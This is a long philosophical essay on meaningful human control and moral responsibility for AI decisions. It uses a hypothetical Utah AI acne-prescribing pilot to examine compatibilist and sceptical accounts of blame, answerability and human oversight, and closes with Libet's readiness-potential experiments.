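In the Utah acne pilot, the system that has to track reasons includes the AI, the questionnaire, the physicians and the list of permitted treatments. Pregnancy, for example, rules out some acne creams. The system meets the tracking condition here only if a patient's pregnancy would change the prescription.

For the first 100 patients, either the AI or the physician who approves the prescription could make that difference. Having both is better than having one, but they can fail for the same reason. If the form doesn't ask about pregnancy and the patient doesn't mention it, neither can respond to it. Tracing responsibility is simplest at this stage. The physician is responsible for the approval if she knows what the AI tends to miss and understands that the patient could fairly blame her. If the company has told her only that the AI is very accurate,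 she may be unable to know what it misses, and responsibility may trace back to whoever failed to tell her.

In the second stage, a physician reviews prescriptions only afterwards, so whether the patient gets the right cream that day depends on the AI. The physician can still call a pregnant patient and change the treatment, so the system as a whole tracks the reason with a delay. That delay may be acceptable for a cream used over several weeks, but later review would be no use for a drug that could do serious harm in one dose. If the physician misses the problem, the continued treatment traces to her, but the original prescription traces to the people at the company and in the state government who decided the AI was ready to prescribe by itself.

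They base that decision partly on the 95% agreement rate, which is weaker evidence of tracking than it seems. The wolf classifier also agreed with people on the photographs it usually saw. If few of the early patients are pregnant, an AI that ignores pregnancy could easily reach that rate. A better test would give the AI pairs of invented patients who differ only in one medically important respect and check whether its prescriptions differ.

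In the last stage, if physicians check one prescription in ten at random, they have a 10% chance of checking any given bad one. There must be 22 bad prescriptions before the chance of checking at least one reaches 90% (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). The separate review of cases with side effects should find harms sooner when patients report them. Random checks help the system respond to a recurring fault, but for most individual patients, tracking depends on the AI and on the limits that people set beforehand.

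At this stage, we can still trace a decision back to the people who chose the treatments and the sampling rate. But while the drunk driver was reckless when he drank, someone who chose a 10% sample after looking carefully at the results from 500 patients may have done nothing wrong. Under meaningful human control, someone can then be answerable for a decision without anyone being to blame, as with the strict answerability that Baum and colleagues defend.

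### Why a cause in the brain is not an excuse

If responsibility depends on responding to reasons, showing that the brain causes an action doesn't show that the person lacked control. When a physician notices an allergy warning and acts on it, she uses her brain to do both, so a complete neural explanation of her decision would have to include whatever brain activity amounted to her noticing the warning.

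The philosopher Eddy Nahmias argues that people confuse determinism with what he calls bypassing, in which people's beliefs, desires and deliberation make no difference to what they do. Determinism doesn't imply bypassing, because deliberation can be one of the causes of an action. In 2010 Nahmias and Dylan Murray reported experiments in which people read about imaginary deterministic worlds. Most of those who said that nobody in these worlds was responsible also agreed with descriptions of bypassing, for example that what people want has no effect on what they do. Most of those who didn't make this mistake said that people could be responsible.

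David Rose and Shaun Nichols later proposed the reverse explanation, that people first judge that nobody in a deterministic world really makes decisions and then infer that wants and deliberation have no effect. If they are right, the surveys don't show that opposition to compatibilism comes from a misunderstanding. Nahmias's distinction would still hold, since it concerns what determinism implies and not what most people think it implies.

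The legal scholar Stephen Morse uses the term "psycholegal error" for the belief that finding a cause of someone's behaviour is enough to excuse it. If a cause were enough, nobody could be guilty, because all behaviour presumably has causes. According to Morse, criminal law excuses people who lack the capacity for rational conduct or who act under serious threats. A brain scan is relevant only if it helps show that a defendant belongs to one of those groups.

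Schleim (2026) agrees in *Free will beyond confusion*, arguing that criminal responsibility depends on what kind of cause an act had. A murder conviction itself requires causation. In Schleim's example, Adam poisons Bob, but Bob dies in a traffic accident before the poison works. Adam is not guilty of murder because his intention and act did not cause Bob's death. Even if Adam had killed Bob, a specific condition such as duress or certain mental disorders might have excused him. A brain tumour would not excuse him automatically, because many people with tumours commit no crimes. An expert would have to assess how far the tumour impaired his perception, thinking and conscious control.

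A hospital could apply the same standard to an overseer. "My brain made me approve it" would be no defence, but "I had a seizure while the case was on my screen" would be a good one. Both the approval and the seizure have causes in the brain, but an overseer can't respond to an allergy warning during a seizure.

### What neuroscience could still show

Compatibilists can accept that some neuroscientific findings would count against responsibility. Schleim says it would be a real problem if unconscious brain activity forced people to act in ways they couldn't consciously oppose. Morse likewise accepts that the law would be in trouble if intentions had no causal effect. If a physician's approvals would be the same whatever she thought about the patient, as the more alarming reading of the timing experiments suggests, she would not have guidance control. Researchers might instead find that fatigue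 or a drug makes her much less responsive to reasons in some circumstances, which would be a reason to excuse her in those circumstances or to change her working hours.

Neil Levy argues in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014) that a person is responsible for an act only if she is conscious of the facts that make it right or wrong, an added requirement that gives neuroscientists more to test. She doesn't have to be conscious of starting a movement, or think of the act in moral terms. To be responsible for approving a harmful cream, a physician would have to be aware that the patient is allergic to it.

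Levy's reason is that consciousness makes information widely available in the mind, so a person can compare it with her other beliefs and values. One of his examples is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who in 1987 drove to his parents-in-law's house and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking. The jury acquitted him. Parks steered the car and must have responded to the road, but if he was asleep, he never weighed what he was doing against his love for his mother-in-law. Levy thinks that behaviour without such awareness doesn't express the person's values as a whole, and that she doesn't control it in the way responsibility requires.

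The main objection to this requirement comes from cases of forgetting and carelessness. Angela Smith describes forgetting a close friend's birthday. She isn't conscious of the date, but her friend may reasonably be hurt, because forgetting can show how little someone cares. George Sher describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car, then forgets about it while she deals with a problem at her children's school. The dog suffers badly, and many people would blame her.

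Levy can say that such people are responsible only if an earlier conscious choice led to the lapse, just as the drunk driver is responsible for choosing to drink. But the woman may never have made such a choice, in which case Levy would accept that she is not to blame. Smith and Sher think this excuses too much. A defender of Levy can reply that people may feel hurt by someone's carelessness, and expect better, even if that person doesn't deserve blame.

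Oversight is likely to involve lapses of attention. On Levy's view, a physician who looks straight at an allergy warning without taking it in is not directly to blame for approving the cream. She might still be to blame for accepting a workload she knew was too heavy, or her manager might be to blame for assigning it. On Sher's view, she could be to blame for the approval itself. Levy and Sher could agree that the screen should make her stop and notice the warning. Levy's requirement seems too strict as a condition of having to answer for something, since it is fair to ask her why she missed the warning. It is more plausible as a condition of deserving blame.

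### Objections to the tracking condition

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that "reasons" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is what leads someone to act, such as a physician's belief that a rash is acne. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting, such as the rash actually being an allergic reaction. Veluwenkamp thinks the responsiveness condition has to concern normative reasons. Some designers have tried to make systems track people's intentions, which would reproduce the physician's mistake. An addict has plenty of motivating reasons to take a drug, but we say he lacks control because he can't respond to the good reasons to stop.

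This creates another difficulty, because some normative reasons apply equally to everyone. If a cream would cause pain, the physician has a reason not to prescribe it, and the programmer and the manager have equal reason to prevent the prescription. Knowing that the system tracks this reason therefore doesn't show which of them is responsible for the result. Veluwenkamp finds it most plausible to let tracking concern only how the system behaves and to use the tracing condition to identify who is responsible. That seems right, and it requires little change to the theory, because the tracing condition already concerns particular people.

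In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) objects that good reasons often don't settle what to do. A doctor may have strong reasons to give an organ to either of two patients, even though neither choice is better and the two aren't exactly equal. There is no common unit for weighing one patient's age against another's children. A system that scores every reason will select a patient, but the scores may be made up. It is then unclear what it would mean for the system to track the reasons, and a doctor who repeats its recommendation can't explain why this patient should have priority. Kozlovski reviews three proposals for deciding which reasons a system should track and finds that none solves the problem.

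The objection is more serious for answerability than for control. People face such choices all the time, and Fischer and Ravizza don't say that they lose control as a result. A system can respond to reasons by ruling out the bad options and changing its recommendation when the facts change enough, even if two acceptable options remain. But someone still has to choose between the two. Kozlovski mentions a suggestion that AI should make no recommendation in these cases, and worries that this would make it much less useful if such cases are common. For organ transplants, that loss of usefulness may be acceptable. If the choice is between two equally suitable acne creams, the patient could pick one.

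Wood (2026) argues that the tracking condition asks too much. Someone who sets an office thermostat controls the temperature, although the thermostat won't adjust for a sick colleague who is coming in and needs a warmer room. If the person setting it forgets about the colleague, they have been careless but haven't lost control. Similarly, a person who fires a gun into the air controls the gun, even though they are using it criminally.

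Wood thinks people can control an autonomous system through limits they set in advance. For example, an anti-tank weapon that can't distinguish tanks from bulldozers may be acceptable where there are no bulldozers. He assumes that the people who deploy the system act in good faith and that it doesn't keep learning while in use.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept much of this. Their "system" includes people and surroundings, and they suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes to keep them away from cyclists. Keeping the weapon away from bulldozers is likewise one way to make the whole system track the relevant reasons. They would still disagree with Wood about the careless user, whom Wood counts as having meaningful control. That may be right for blame, since she could have taken more care. But the mere possibility of setting better limits doesn't protect the colleague or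 the patient, so a regulator has good reason to keep the more demanding condition.

Baum and colleagues' anticipatory oversight also works through limits set in advance. They distinguish proximal reasons, such as a reason to brake now, from distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely. A self-driving car can respond well to proximal reasons while neglecting distal ones. Human employees pick up distal reasons through training and conversation, and a manager can ask whether they see why something matters. Baum and colleagues think people can't rely on this with AI agents and must state the broader reasons explicitly. Instructing an AI agent to refer any choice between finely balanced options to a person would also deal with some of Kozlovski's cases.

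A more practical complaint is that the theory gives engineers too little guidance. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, says that different fields have interpreted the theory differently and proposes common principles for applying it. Researchers on automated driving have already tried to score how much meaningful control each person involved, from the driver to the vehicle's designer, can exercise. Such scores may show where control is weakest, but they can't determine how much responsiveness is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that depends on the setting and the stakes.

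### Whether an AI could meet the conditions

Responsiveness to reasons is not by definition limited to humans. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons and be traceable to a human, but they stipulate both requirements in their definitions. If an AI system could recognise moral reasons, act on them and take responsibility for what it did, a compatibilist would need a further argument to deny that it was responsible.

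List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that an AI could at least have free will. He gives three conditions:

1. It is an intentional agent, which means that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. It has alternative possibilities to choose from.
3. Those states control its actions, so that it would have acted differently if they had been different.

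The second condition requires alternatives, which Fischer thinks responsibility doesn't need. List says a deterministic system can have them. A full description of a computer's circuits may allow only one next state, while a description of the system's goals and beliefs leaves several actions open, because many different circuit states fit the same goals and beliefs and can lead to different actions. List thinks the description of goals and beliefs is the relevant one for deciding what an agent can do. This won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether this system, in exactly this state, could have acted otherwise. But the same problem arises for List's account of human choice, so it doesn't give people an advantage over machines.

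To decide whether a system meets the conditions, List asks whether explaining what it does requires treating it as an agent that makes choices. A thermostat and a simple chess program fail, because a mechanical explanation is enough. A system so complex that nobody could explain its behaviour without mentioning its goals and beliefs might pass. List acknowledges a dispute about whether language models have stable beliefs, since they can give inconsistent answers when users rephrase a question. He regards this as largely a matter for research.

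Free will in List's sense is not enough for moral responsibility, which also requires moral agency, including the capacity to think about right and wrong. He thinks that great apes probably have free will, but people don't hold them morally responsible. List therefore concludes only that AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for responsibility, not that present systems are responsible for anything.

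Fischer and Ravizza's conditions lead to a similar result. AI models can already identify moral reasons in a description of a case and change their advice when the facts change. It is harder to say whether they do so in the regular pattern that the theory requires, and harder still to say whether they meet the ownership condition, which requires an AI to believe, on good evidence, that it is a fair target for praise and blame. Its developers could train it to say so, and perhaps to believe it, but that might count as indoctrination, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list among the things that undermine ownership. But parents also teach children to see themselves as responsible before the children can judge whether they are. A compatibilist who excludes the AI on this ground has to explain how its training differs from a child's upbringing, as in the manipulation argument.

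One way to reserve responsibility for humans is to require consciousness. List treats consciousness as separate from free will, but a critic could say that a being that feels nothing can't understand what it is to hurt a patient. Levy's consciousness requirement may not support this objection, because by consciousness he means that information is widely available for reasoning and action, and a machine might meet that condition without having any experiences. The critic would need the stronger claim that responsibility requires feeling, and would have to defend it without circular reasoning.

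Alternatively, "autonomy" may mean different things in the two cases. Battaglia, a philosopher at the University of Salento, distinguishes the autonomy of a system that can operate by itself from the autonomy that moral agency requires, and thinks this distinction supports never giving machines authority over human life and death. The distinction is sound, since an autopilot can fly for hours without being a moral agent. But it shows only that operating alone is not sufficient for moral agency, which leaves open whether a machine could have both kinds of autonomy.

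Under compatibilism, therefore, whether only humans can be responsible depends on what machines can do, which may change. List notes that some philosophers already regard companies as responsible agents because they have goals and procedures for responding to reasons. Those who accept this don't usually think it relieves the company's managers of responsibility. Similarly, the people who built a responsible AI or decided to use it would not automatically stop being responsible.

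Oversight would still have a purpose if an AI became a responsible agent. Hospitals supervise junior doctors, who are fully responsible for what they do, because junior doctors make mistakes and more experienced colleagues can catch some of them. A hospital could no longer argue that it needs a human overseer so that there is someone to hold responsible, but it could still argue that an overseer could catch some of the AI's mistakes, such as prescribing the wrong cream.

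## The sceptical view that no one deserves blame but oversight can stand

An overseer can catch an AI's mistake whether or not she would deserve blame for missing it. Responsibility sceptics, who reject basic desert, think that most practices of holding people responsible can also work without deserved blame. Most current sceptics think that people who do wrong should explain themselves, make up for the harm and try to change. They can therefore deny that people have the control that deserved blame requires and still want a physician to check an AI's prescriptions.

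### Arguments that do not depend on Libet

The philosopher Galen Strawson argues that true responsibility is impossible, whatever the laws of physics are like. Suppose a physician approves a prescription without reading the patient's answers because she cares more about getting home than about a stranger's skin. Applied to her, the argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out goes roughly as follows:

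1. When she acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including her priorities.
2. To be truly responsible for the act, she must be truly responsible for being that way, at least in some respects.
3. That requires her to have chosen her priorities consciously and for reasons.
4. To choose them for reasons, she must already have had values to choose by.
5. To be truly responsible for that choice, she must have chosen those values too, in the light of still earlier ones, and so on without end.

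Strawson argues that nobody is truly responsible, because nobody can complete an infinite series of choices. Kane hoped to stop a similar regress with choices that have no sufficient cause, but this doesn't obviously help against Strawson. If the businesswoman in Kane's example stops to help for a moral reason, she does so because of values she already had.

Strawson defines true responsibility as the kind that would make it intelligible for some people to deserve eternal torment in hell and others eternal bliss in heaven. Some critics object that people who blame a careless physician mean something much milder. Others, including Alfred Mele and Randolph Clarke, question the second step. Even if the physician's priorities were not up to her, it may have been up to her whether to read the form. Strawson's defenders doubt that an act could be up to her if nothing that contributed to it was.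 His argument is more convincing against the claim that someone could deserve hell than against the claim that the physician deserves a reprimand.

Pereboom and Gregg Caruso defend hard incompatibilism by rejecting each account of free will in turn. They use the manipulation argument against compatibilism. Pereboom argues that on accounts like Kane's, the agent disappears at the moment when she needs to be in control. Suppose the physician's conscience and her wish to go home motivate her equally. On these accounts, only events cause her decision, such as her having these two motives. Those events don't settle which way she will decide, and nothing else about her does either.

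According to *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Pereboom thinks that philosophers who say free choices have no cause either bring causes back in under another name or fail to explain how the person has any control. He accepts that agent causation could provide this control, but not that it fits our best physical theories. If physics fixes how probable each movement of the body's particles is, it would be an astonishing coincidence for free agents always to choose in line with those probabilities. This leaves him with scepticism, but an argument by elimination fails if any one of the eliminations does, and a compatibilist who thinks the manipulated Plum is blameworthy will not accept that compatibilism has been ruled out.

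Neil Levy argues from luck that no one deserves blame. Luck shapes a person's character and circumstances, and it also affects her at the time of the act, as when her attention wanders at the wrong moment. She can try to improve her character, but how she tries depends on the character she already has or on more luck at the time she tries. Levy also thinks luck often determines what people know. A sixteenth-century surgeon who infected a patient with unwashed hands was not to blame, because nobody had yet discovered germs. Some philosophers, such as Robert Hartman, accept that luck is everywhere but argue that it can affect what people deserve without cancelling it.

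The readiness potential does not appear in any of these arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Levy, Pereboom and Caruso among the many philosophers who reject the neuroscientific argument against responsibility.

### From brain science in general to scepticism

Some scientists reach a similar view from the general picture of the brain as a physical mechanism. Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, agree with Stephen Morse that criminal law requires only that people be minimally rational. Neuroscience doesn't threaten that requirement, so in that sense it changes nothing. But they think people's sense of justice, which the law relies on for support, requires more than minimal rationality. When people are told that a killer has an abnormal brain, they ask whether it was really him or his brain, as if the two were separate.

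Greene and Cohen imagine a murderer called Mr Puppet. At his trial, a scientist testifies that he selected every one of Mr Puppet's genes and scripted every significant event in his life. He picked a mother who would let the baby cry for hours and told relatives, teachers and friends what to say. The scientist's plans work for 95% of the people he designs. Mr Puppet is as rational as other murderers, so the law would hold him fully responsible, but Greene and Cohen expect most people to pity him. They ask how he differs from anyone else, since nobody controls their genes or early environment.

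This is close to the manipulation argument. Greene and Cohen think that neuroscience will make such arguments more vivid. Every influence on behaviour, from genes to a grandmother's advice, has to act through the brain, which they call a bottleneck. They imagine a future scanner that shows a person a film of the brain activity that led her to choose salad over soup. They predict that jurors who grew up with such films would see little point in asking whether a killer truly deserves to suffer. The law would still punish people, but for the sake of the consequences.

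A compatibilist could watch the same film and see a person weighing her reasons. Psychologists' results conflict on whether most viewers would react as Greene and Cohen expect. In 2014 Azim Shariff and colleagues reported that people who had read a passage rejecting free will recommended a sentence about half as long as other participants did for a man who had beaten someone to death. Students also became less punitive after a term of introductory neuroscience, but not after a term of geography. However, *Does Watching a Play about the Teenage Brain Affect Attitudes* reports that a later series of similar studies found no effect on blame or punishment.

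The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky goes further in *Determined* (2023), arguing that nobody deserves blame or praise and that the law should stop using the idea of responsibility. Carle and White's *Free Agents vs. Determined* quotes a message in which he says that an influence such as exposure to alcohol before birth can be like a massive cable leading to later behaviour. Most influences are more like silk threads, but enough threads together are as strong as the cable. Sapolsky also warns against treating unpredictability as freedom. A simple rule can determine each stage of a seashell's pattern, yet the only way to find out the final pattern is to work through every stage.

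Carle and White reply that scientists can't test whether determinism is true. But even if every act has causes "all the way down", as Sapolsky puts it, one still needs a reason to think that such causes rule out responsibility. Strawson and Pereboom try to provide one. If they succeed, Sapolsky's biology illustrates in detail a conclusion they reached without it.

### What sceptics put in the place of desert

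In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom reject only one kind of responsibility, which is accountability in the sense that makes people deserve resentment and retribution. They keep role responsibility and extend it even to machines, such as an AI that has the job of locating landmines. They keep civil liability because a victim's right to compensation doesn't depend on whether the person who negligently harmed him deserves to suffer. They also keep answerability and the idea that an act can reflect what someone is like. For example, Einstein said in 1929 that he claimed credit for nothing because forces beyond his control determined everything, but one can still call him exceptionally original.

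In Pereboom's account, forward-looking responsibility aims at protection, reconciliation and moral formation (helping wrongdoers become better people). He describes blame as a conversation in which someone asks a wrongdoer why she acted as she did and whether she thinks it was right. If her answer shows a tendency to act badly, the other person asks her to work on changing it. The wrongdoer must be able to respond to reasons, so Pereboom keeps Fischer's condition but uses it to decide who can take part in the conversation. Instead of resentment, he recommends disappointment, sorrow and moral concern, which he thinks provoke less resistance.

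Conversation may not stop a violent offender. Pereboom compares detaining such people to quarantine. People may isolate the carrier of a dangerous disease to protect themselves, even though he isn't to blame for being ill. The same right of self-defence allows them to detain a dangerous criminal, even though he doesn't deserve to suffer. But they may do only as much harm as their protection requires, and they must try to rehabilitate him, as they would try to cure the carrier. Caruso adds a public-health approach to the model, which prioritises preventing crime by addressing its social causes.

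Carle and White criticise the version that Sapolsky adopts, which appears to skip conviction and go straight to assessing how dangerous someone is. The factors that best predict violence include living in a poor neighbourhood, unemployment, mental disorder and youth. Courts often treat youth as a reason for leniency, but in a risk assessment it counts against the defendant. Pereboom would detain people only after a conviction, which answers part of this criticism, but his model still needs some way to decide how certain a prediction of danger must be. Desert can also limit punishment. *Exploring Free Will Beliefs and Attitudes Towards Punishment* notes that retributive punishment should in principle be proportionate to the wrong, while the aim of preventing harm can justify severe restrictions.

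Bruce Waller, another sceptic, distinguished moral responsibility from take-charge responsibility, which a person has for the projects and plans she takes on. Someone can take charge of organising a conference without deserving blame if a snowstorm keeps the speakers away. Sceptics would say she doesn't deserve blame even if the conference fails because she was lazy, since her laziness also has causes beyond her control. Daniel Dennett thought that people gain control by taking responsibility even for accidents. Waller replied that blaming people for what they can't control often makes them helpless and apathetic.

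Waller proposed replacing blame with what he called a no-blame systems approach. According to Waller, Toyota expected workers in its early factories to follow orders without question and fired those who made mistakes. Workers hid their mistakes or shifted the blame, so small faults grew and cars left the line with several defects. Toyota then began to treat workers who reported problems as helping to improve the process, and looked for causes beyond the individual. Waller credits these changes for the company's later reputation for quality. He says that air traffic control also began treating errors as signs of problems in the system, and that the error rate fell dramatically.

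These examples make it plausible that fear of blame leads people to conceal errors. But they are before-and-after stories, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement. A manager who believes that some people deserve blame could also adopt Waller's approach, just to hear about faults early.

### Gogoshin's argument about AI

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) applies these ideas to responsibility gaps. She shares the sceptics' criticism of blame without relying on their arguments about free will. She accepts that AI systems can't be morally responsible and that this creates gaps, but denies that the gaps put people in a significantly new or worse position.

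Gogoshin first asks what blame is for. Philosophers have said that it deters wrongdoing, makes people more sensitive to moral reasons, expresses protest and a demand for respect, and helps settle what people owe one another. She groups these under two main purposes. Blame is supposed to make people behave responsibly, which reduces harm, and to make wrongdoers repair the harm they have done. Both help people trust each other and cooperate.

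In her view, actual blame serves these purposes unreliably. A driver may keep to the speed limit to avoid a fine and never come to care about the people he might hit. Blame can also enforce bad norms as effectively as good ones. Hanna Pickard has found that holding people responsible without blaming them works better in treating addiction. Wrongdoers who are poor or in prison may be unable to make amends, and others then blame them again for that.

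Gogoshin next considers two kinds of security that AI might threaten. People want to know that those around them will behave predictably, and they want someone to hold to account when things go wrong.

On predictability, she says developers can restrict what an AI does or train it to follow human norms, and can estimate its error rate and keep it out of use until the risk is acceptable. She adds that humans are often unreliable too, and that machines lack the selfish impulses and righteous anger behind many atrocities. She also says that AI systems can't correct themselves. This is less true now than when she wrote, since current models often check and revise their work, but her argument doesn't depend on that claim.

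Gogoshin thinks that the security people get from holding someone to account is partly false. An apology from a responsible adult may repair little, and nobody can demand sincere remorse. An AI is often easier to reform than a person. People also already have ways of dealing with harm by young children and animals without holding them responsible. Some people may still feel dissatisfied that there is nobody to blame, but she thinks they should resist this feeling insofar as it is a wish for retribution.

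She also considers the complaint that nobody can see how an AI reaches its decisions. People can't see into each other's minds either, and often invent reasons for their actions afterwards. She suggests that people's real concern is that AI lacks the ability to respond directly to moral reasons. She thinks humans should strive for this ability, but that it is too high a standard for AI.

Gogoshin sees a more pressing danger in people who might release an AI too early, use it in the wrong setting or give it too much authority. She therefore wants those with a legitimate stake in a system to take what she calls front-end control and fully endorse its use before it starts. They need to know what it does, how often it fails and how badly. They must also consent on moral grounds, which depends on whether the system is necessary and serves the public interest. Because they took charge together,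 they share responsibility for managing the consequences and treat mistakes as opportunities to improve the system.

Gogoshin answers three objections. A consequentialist might say that blame has good effects even if nobody deserves it, so there is no reason to drop it. She replies that social control is not necessarily the right aim, since cooperation and sensitivity to moral reasons matter more, and that people can achieve the good effects in other ways. Blaming an AI would be ineffective in any case. Others might fear losing praise, which can motivate people. She replies that praise can misfire too, and that people who work with AI might share the credit. Critics might also call her proposal too idealistic. She answers that her main purpose was to show how badly present practices work, and that drastic change is justified if it is possible.

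The reply to the consequentialist is the least secure, because it is an empirical question whether other methods would deter people as well as blame does. Gogoshin is also more radical than Pereboom, since she rejects forward-looking blame as well as desert. She leaves open who the legitimate stakeholders are, which matters if patients, physicians and the company disagree.

Front-end control resembles the anticipatory oversight that Baum and colleagues describe, and parts of the Utah pilot already work this way. Gogoshin would also ask whether patients had a real say. But nobody can foresee every failure, so a group that takes charge at the start still needs people who watch the system afterwards and can stop it. Gogoshin's argument supports having such people, but it doesn't show that one of them must approve every prescription.

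### Holding the Utah physician to account

Suppose that in the pilot's first stage a physician approves a cream although the patient's answers mention an allergy to it, and it burns his face. A sceptic who follows Pereboom and Waller would first ask her why she approved it. She may have skipped the answers because she was in a hurry, or missed the allergy because the screen listed it below many other details.

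If she was in a hurry, she should admit that she acted badly and say what she will change. A colleague might check her reviews for a few weeks. She can apologise to the patient by acknowledging the wrong and expressing regret, and he can seek compensation for the injury. The company should check her other recent approvals, since more patients may be at risk. If the screen hid the allergy, the company should fix it and find out whether other physicians have missed allergies for the same reason.

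If she keeps approving prescriptions unread, the company can stop her reviewing them and the licensing board can restrict her licence. Both measures would be meant to protect patients, so they should be no stricter than the danger requires and should end if she becomes reliable. This looks much like ordinary professional discipline. But if she had retired and a penalty could no longer protect, teach or deter anyone, the sceptic would see no reason for one, while a believer in basic desert could still think she should suffer some penalty.

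### The other reasons for oversight

Without basic desert, the case for oversight can no longer include the claim that a human can deserve blame for a bad decision, but the claim that oversight catches errors may become stronger. A physician who expects people to treat her report as useful has less reason to hide that she nearly approved the wrong cream, and the company can learn from the near miss.

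A sceptic can still use incentives but has to design them carefully. A physician who would lose her licence for any mistake has a reason to be careful, but also a reason to hide her mistakes. A company that follows Waller would therefore penalise concealment but not honestly reported mistakes. Pereboom also has doubts about justifying penalties by deterrence alone, because that could permit treating one person harshly to frighten others. A modest penalty that a physician knew about when she took the job is easier to defend.

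People affected by a decision can still ask for a justification, since Pereboom bases answerability on his three aims.

Legitimacy is harder to preserve in criminal courts. If judges no longer have to decide what an offender deserves, more of their job is estimating how dangerous the offender is. Carle and White report that American authorities already use statistical predictions in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. So scepticism could make it easier to argue for replacing the judge with a program. A sceptic can answer that the offender must still be able to challenge the prediction, and that someone with legal authority must justify restricting the offender's liberty. These are good reasons to keep a judge, but they come from ideas about fair procedure, not from scepticism.

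Peter Strawson, Galen's father, raised a concern about respect in 1962. He thought that if people gave up resentment and gratitude, they might come to see one another as objects to manage. An overseer who saw patients only as sources of error reports would lose much of what makes human attention valuable. Pereboom agrees that this attitude would damage relationships but denies that scepticism leads to it. A sceptic can still love people, feel hurt by them and be thankful to them, as one can thank a small child for a kindness without thinking the child deserves praise.

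### Objections to scepticism

Fischer thinks the metaphysical arguments don't show that people lack basic desert. Against Galen Strawson, he points out that nobody controls everything an act depends on. A physician can read a form only because the sun keeps shining, but it would be absurd to say she must control the sun to be responsible for not reading it. Strawson's defenders reply that the argument requires control only over something that helps explain the act, not over every factor. A compatibilist can say that the physician's own deliberation is such a factor. The sceptic will then ask what explains her deliberation, which raises the original dispute again.

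Fischer also argues that scepticism leaves out important parts of what people believe about responsibility after careful thought. Suppose a physician takes a bribe to approve a cream that she knows will burn patients. A victim may think that she owes him more than a plan for improving herself, and that she should suffer for what she did even if she will never do it again. Pereboom can include acknowledgement of the past wrong under reconciliation, but not the thought that she should suffer for it, which Fischer would regard as part of what is missing. If Fischer is right, blame is again a reason for oversight, but the other reasons hold whether or not he is right.

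A more practical fear is that overseers who don't think they can deserve blame will take less care. In an experiment by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler, people cheated more on a task after reading that free will is an illusion. Davide Rigoni and colleagues linked weaker belief in free will to weaker monitoring of one's own errors, which would be a serious fault in a reviewer.

But other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce the cheating result. In a 2023 analysis of 145 experiments, Oliver Genschow and colleagues found that such texts slightly reduce belief in free will, but they saw little evidence that this changes behaviour. Critics add that the texts don't represent what most sceptics believe. Telling a physician that she has no free will is different from telling her that she must explain her mistakes and may lose her licence if she keeps making them. The experiments therefore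 give little reason to expect scepticism to make overseers careless, though they don't show what would happen if a whole profession gave up the idea of desert.

The philosopher Saul Smilansky thinks the risk is great enough that sceptics should keep quiet and let people go on believing in free will and desert. In a hospital, this would mean letting reviewers believe they deserve blame when they don't. If Waller is right about the factories, keeping quiet would also preserve the fear that makes people hide mistakes.

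Blameless reporting has limits because it relies on people to report honestly. If an executive deletes complaints about side effects so that her company can move to the next stage of a pilot, she undermines the reporting system, and it would be absurd to treat her like someone who reported a mistake. American aviation regulators already make this distinction by generally waiving penalties for pilots and controllers who promptly report an unintended violation, but not for those who broke the rules deliberately.

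A sceptic can make the same distinction without mentioning desert, because honest reporters need encouragement and people who conceal dangers need to be stopped. The company can therefore dismiss the executive, and the state can bar her from similar work. But after that she may no longer threaten patients. Carle and White raise this problem with the example of Bernie Madoff, a rich financier who ran an enormous fraud but showed no sign of future violence. A quarantine system based on the risk of violence would free him while detaining a poor man with a high risk score.

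The sceptic could still support punishing the executive to deter others. That would mean harming her partly for their benefit, which is one of Pereboom's own objections to deterrence theories. The sceptic could limit the penalty and announce it in advance, but someone who believes in desert can also say that she has earned the punishment.

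## Do brain recordings show that decisions precede awareness?

Compatibilists and responsibility sceptics both expect an overseer to think about a case and act on what she thinks. If her brain has settled the decision before she is aware of making it, her thinking may come too late to matter. She would then be poorly placed to explain the decision, whether or not she deserved blame for it. Most of the evidence for this possibility comes from experiments in which people make a small movement whenever they feel like it.

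### Libet's experiment

Libet and colleagues published results from five people in 1983. Each participant watched a spot of light circle a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After waiting for at least one full turn, they flicked the fingers or wrist of their right hand at any moment. Libet told some participants not to plan the movement but to let the urge "appear on its own at any time".

Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity, and electrodes on the forearm showed when the muscle began to contract. After each movement, the participant reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move, which gave the W time. In other trials, participants reported when they felt a weak pulse on the hand, and Libet compared their reports with the pulse's actual time. They tended to place the pulse about 50 milliseconds too early, so he corrected W time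 by moving it 50 milliseconds later.

The readiness potential is hard to see in a recording of a single movement because so much else is going on in the brain. Libet's team therefore took 40 recordings, lined them up at the moment when the muscle contracted, and averaged them, so that activity unrelated to the movement would mostly cancel out. For movements that people said they hadn't planned, the average timeline was:

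- 550 milliseconds before the movement, the readiness potential began.
- 200 milliseconds before it, people reported first wanting to move (150 milliseconds after Libet's correction).
- At zero, the muscle began to contract.

When people said they had planned some of the movements, the readiness potential began about a second before the muscle contracted.

Other laboratories have confirmed the order of events. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis that pooled almost 40 experiments of this kind. In the six published studies that allowed the comparison, brain activity began on average 479 milliseconds before W time.

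Libet concluded that the brain starts such movements unconsciously, but he didn't think this made them inevitable. He believed that people could still consciously veto a movement during about the first 100 of the 150 milliseconds between becoming aware of the urge and moving. After that, it is too late because the motor cortex is already activating the nerve cells in the spinal cord. As evidence for the veto, he reported that when people prepared to move at a set time and then held back, the readiness potential built up and then faded.

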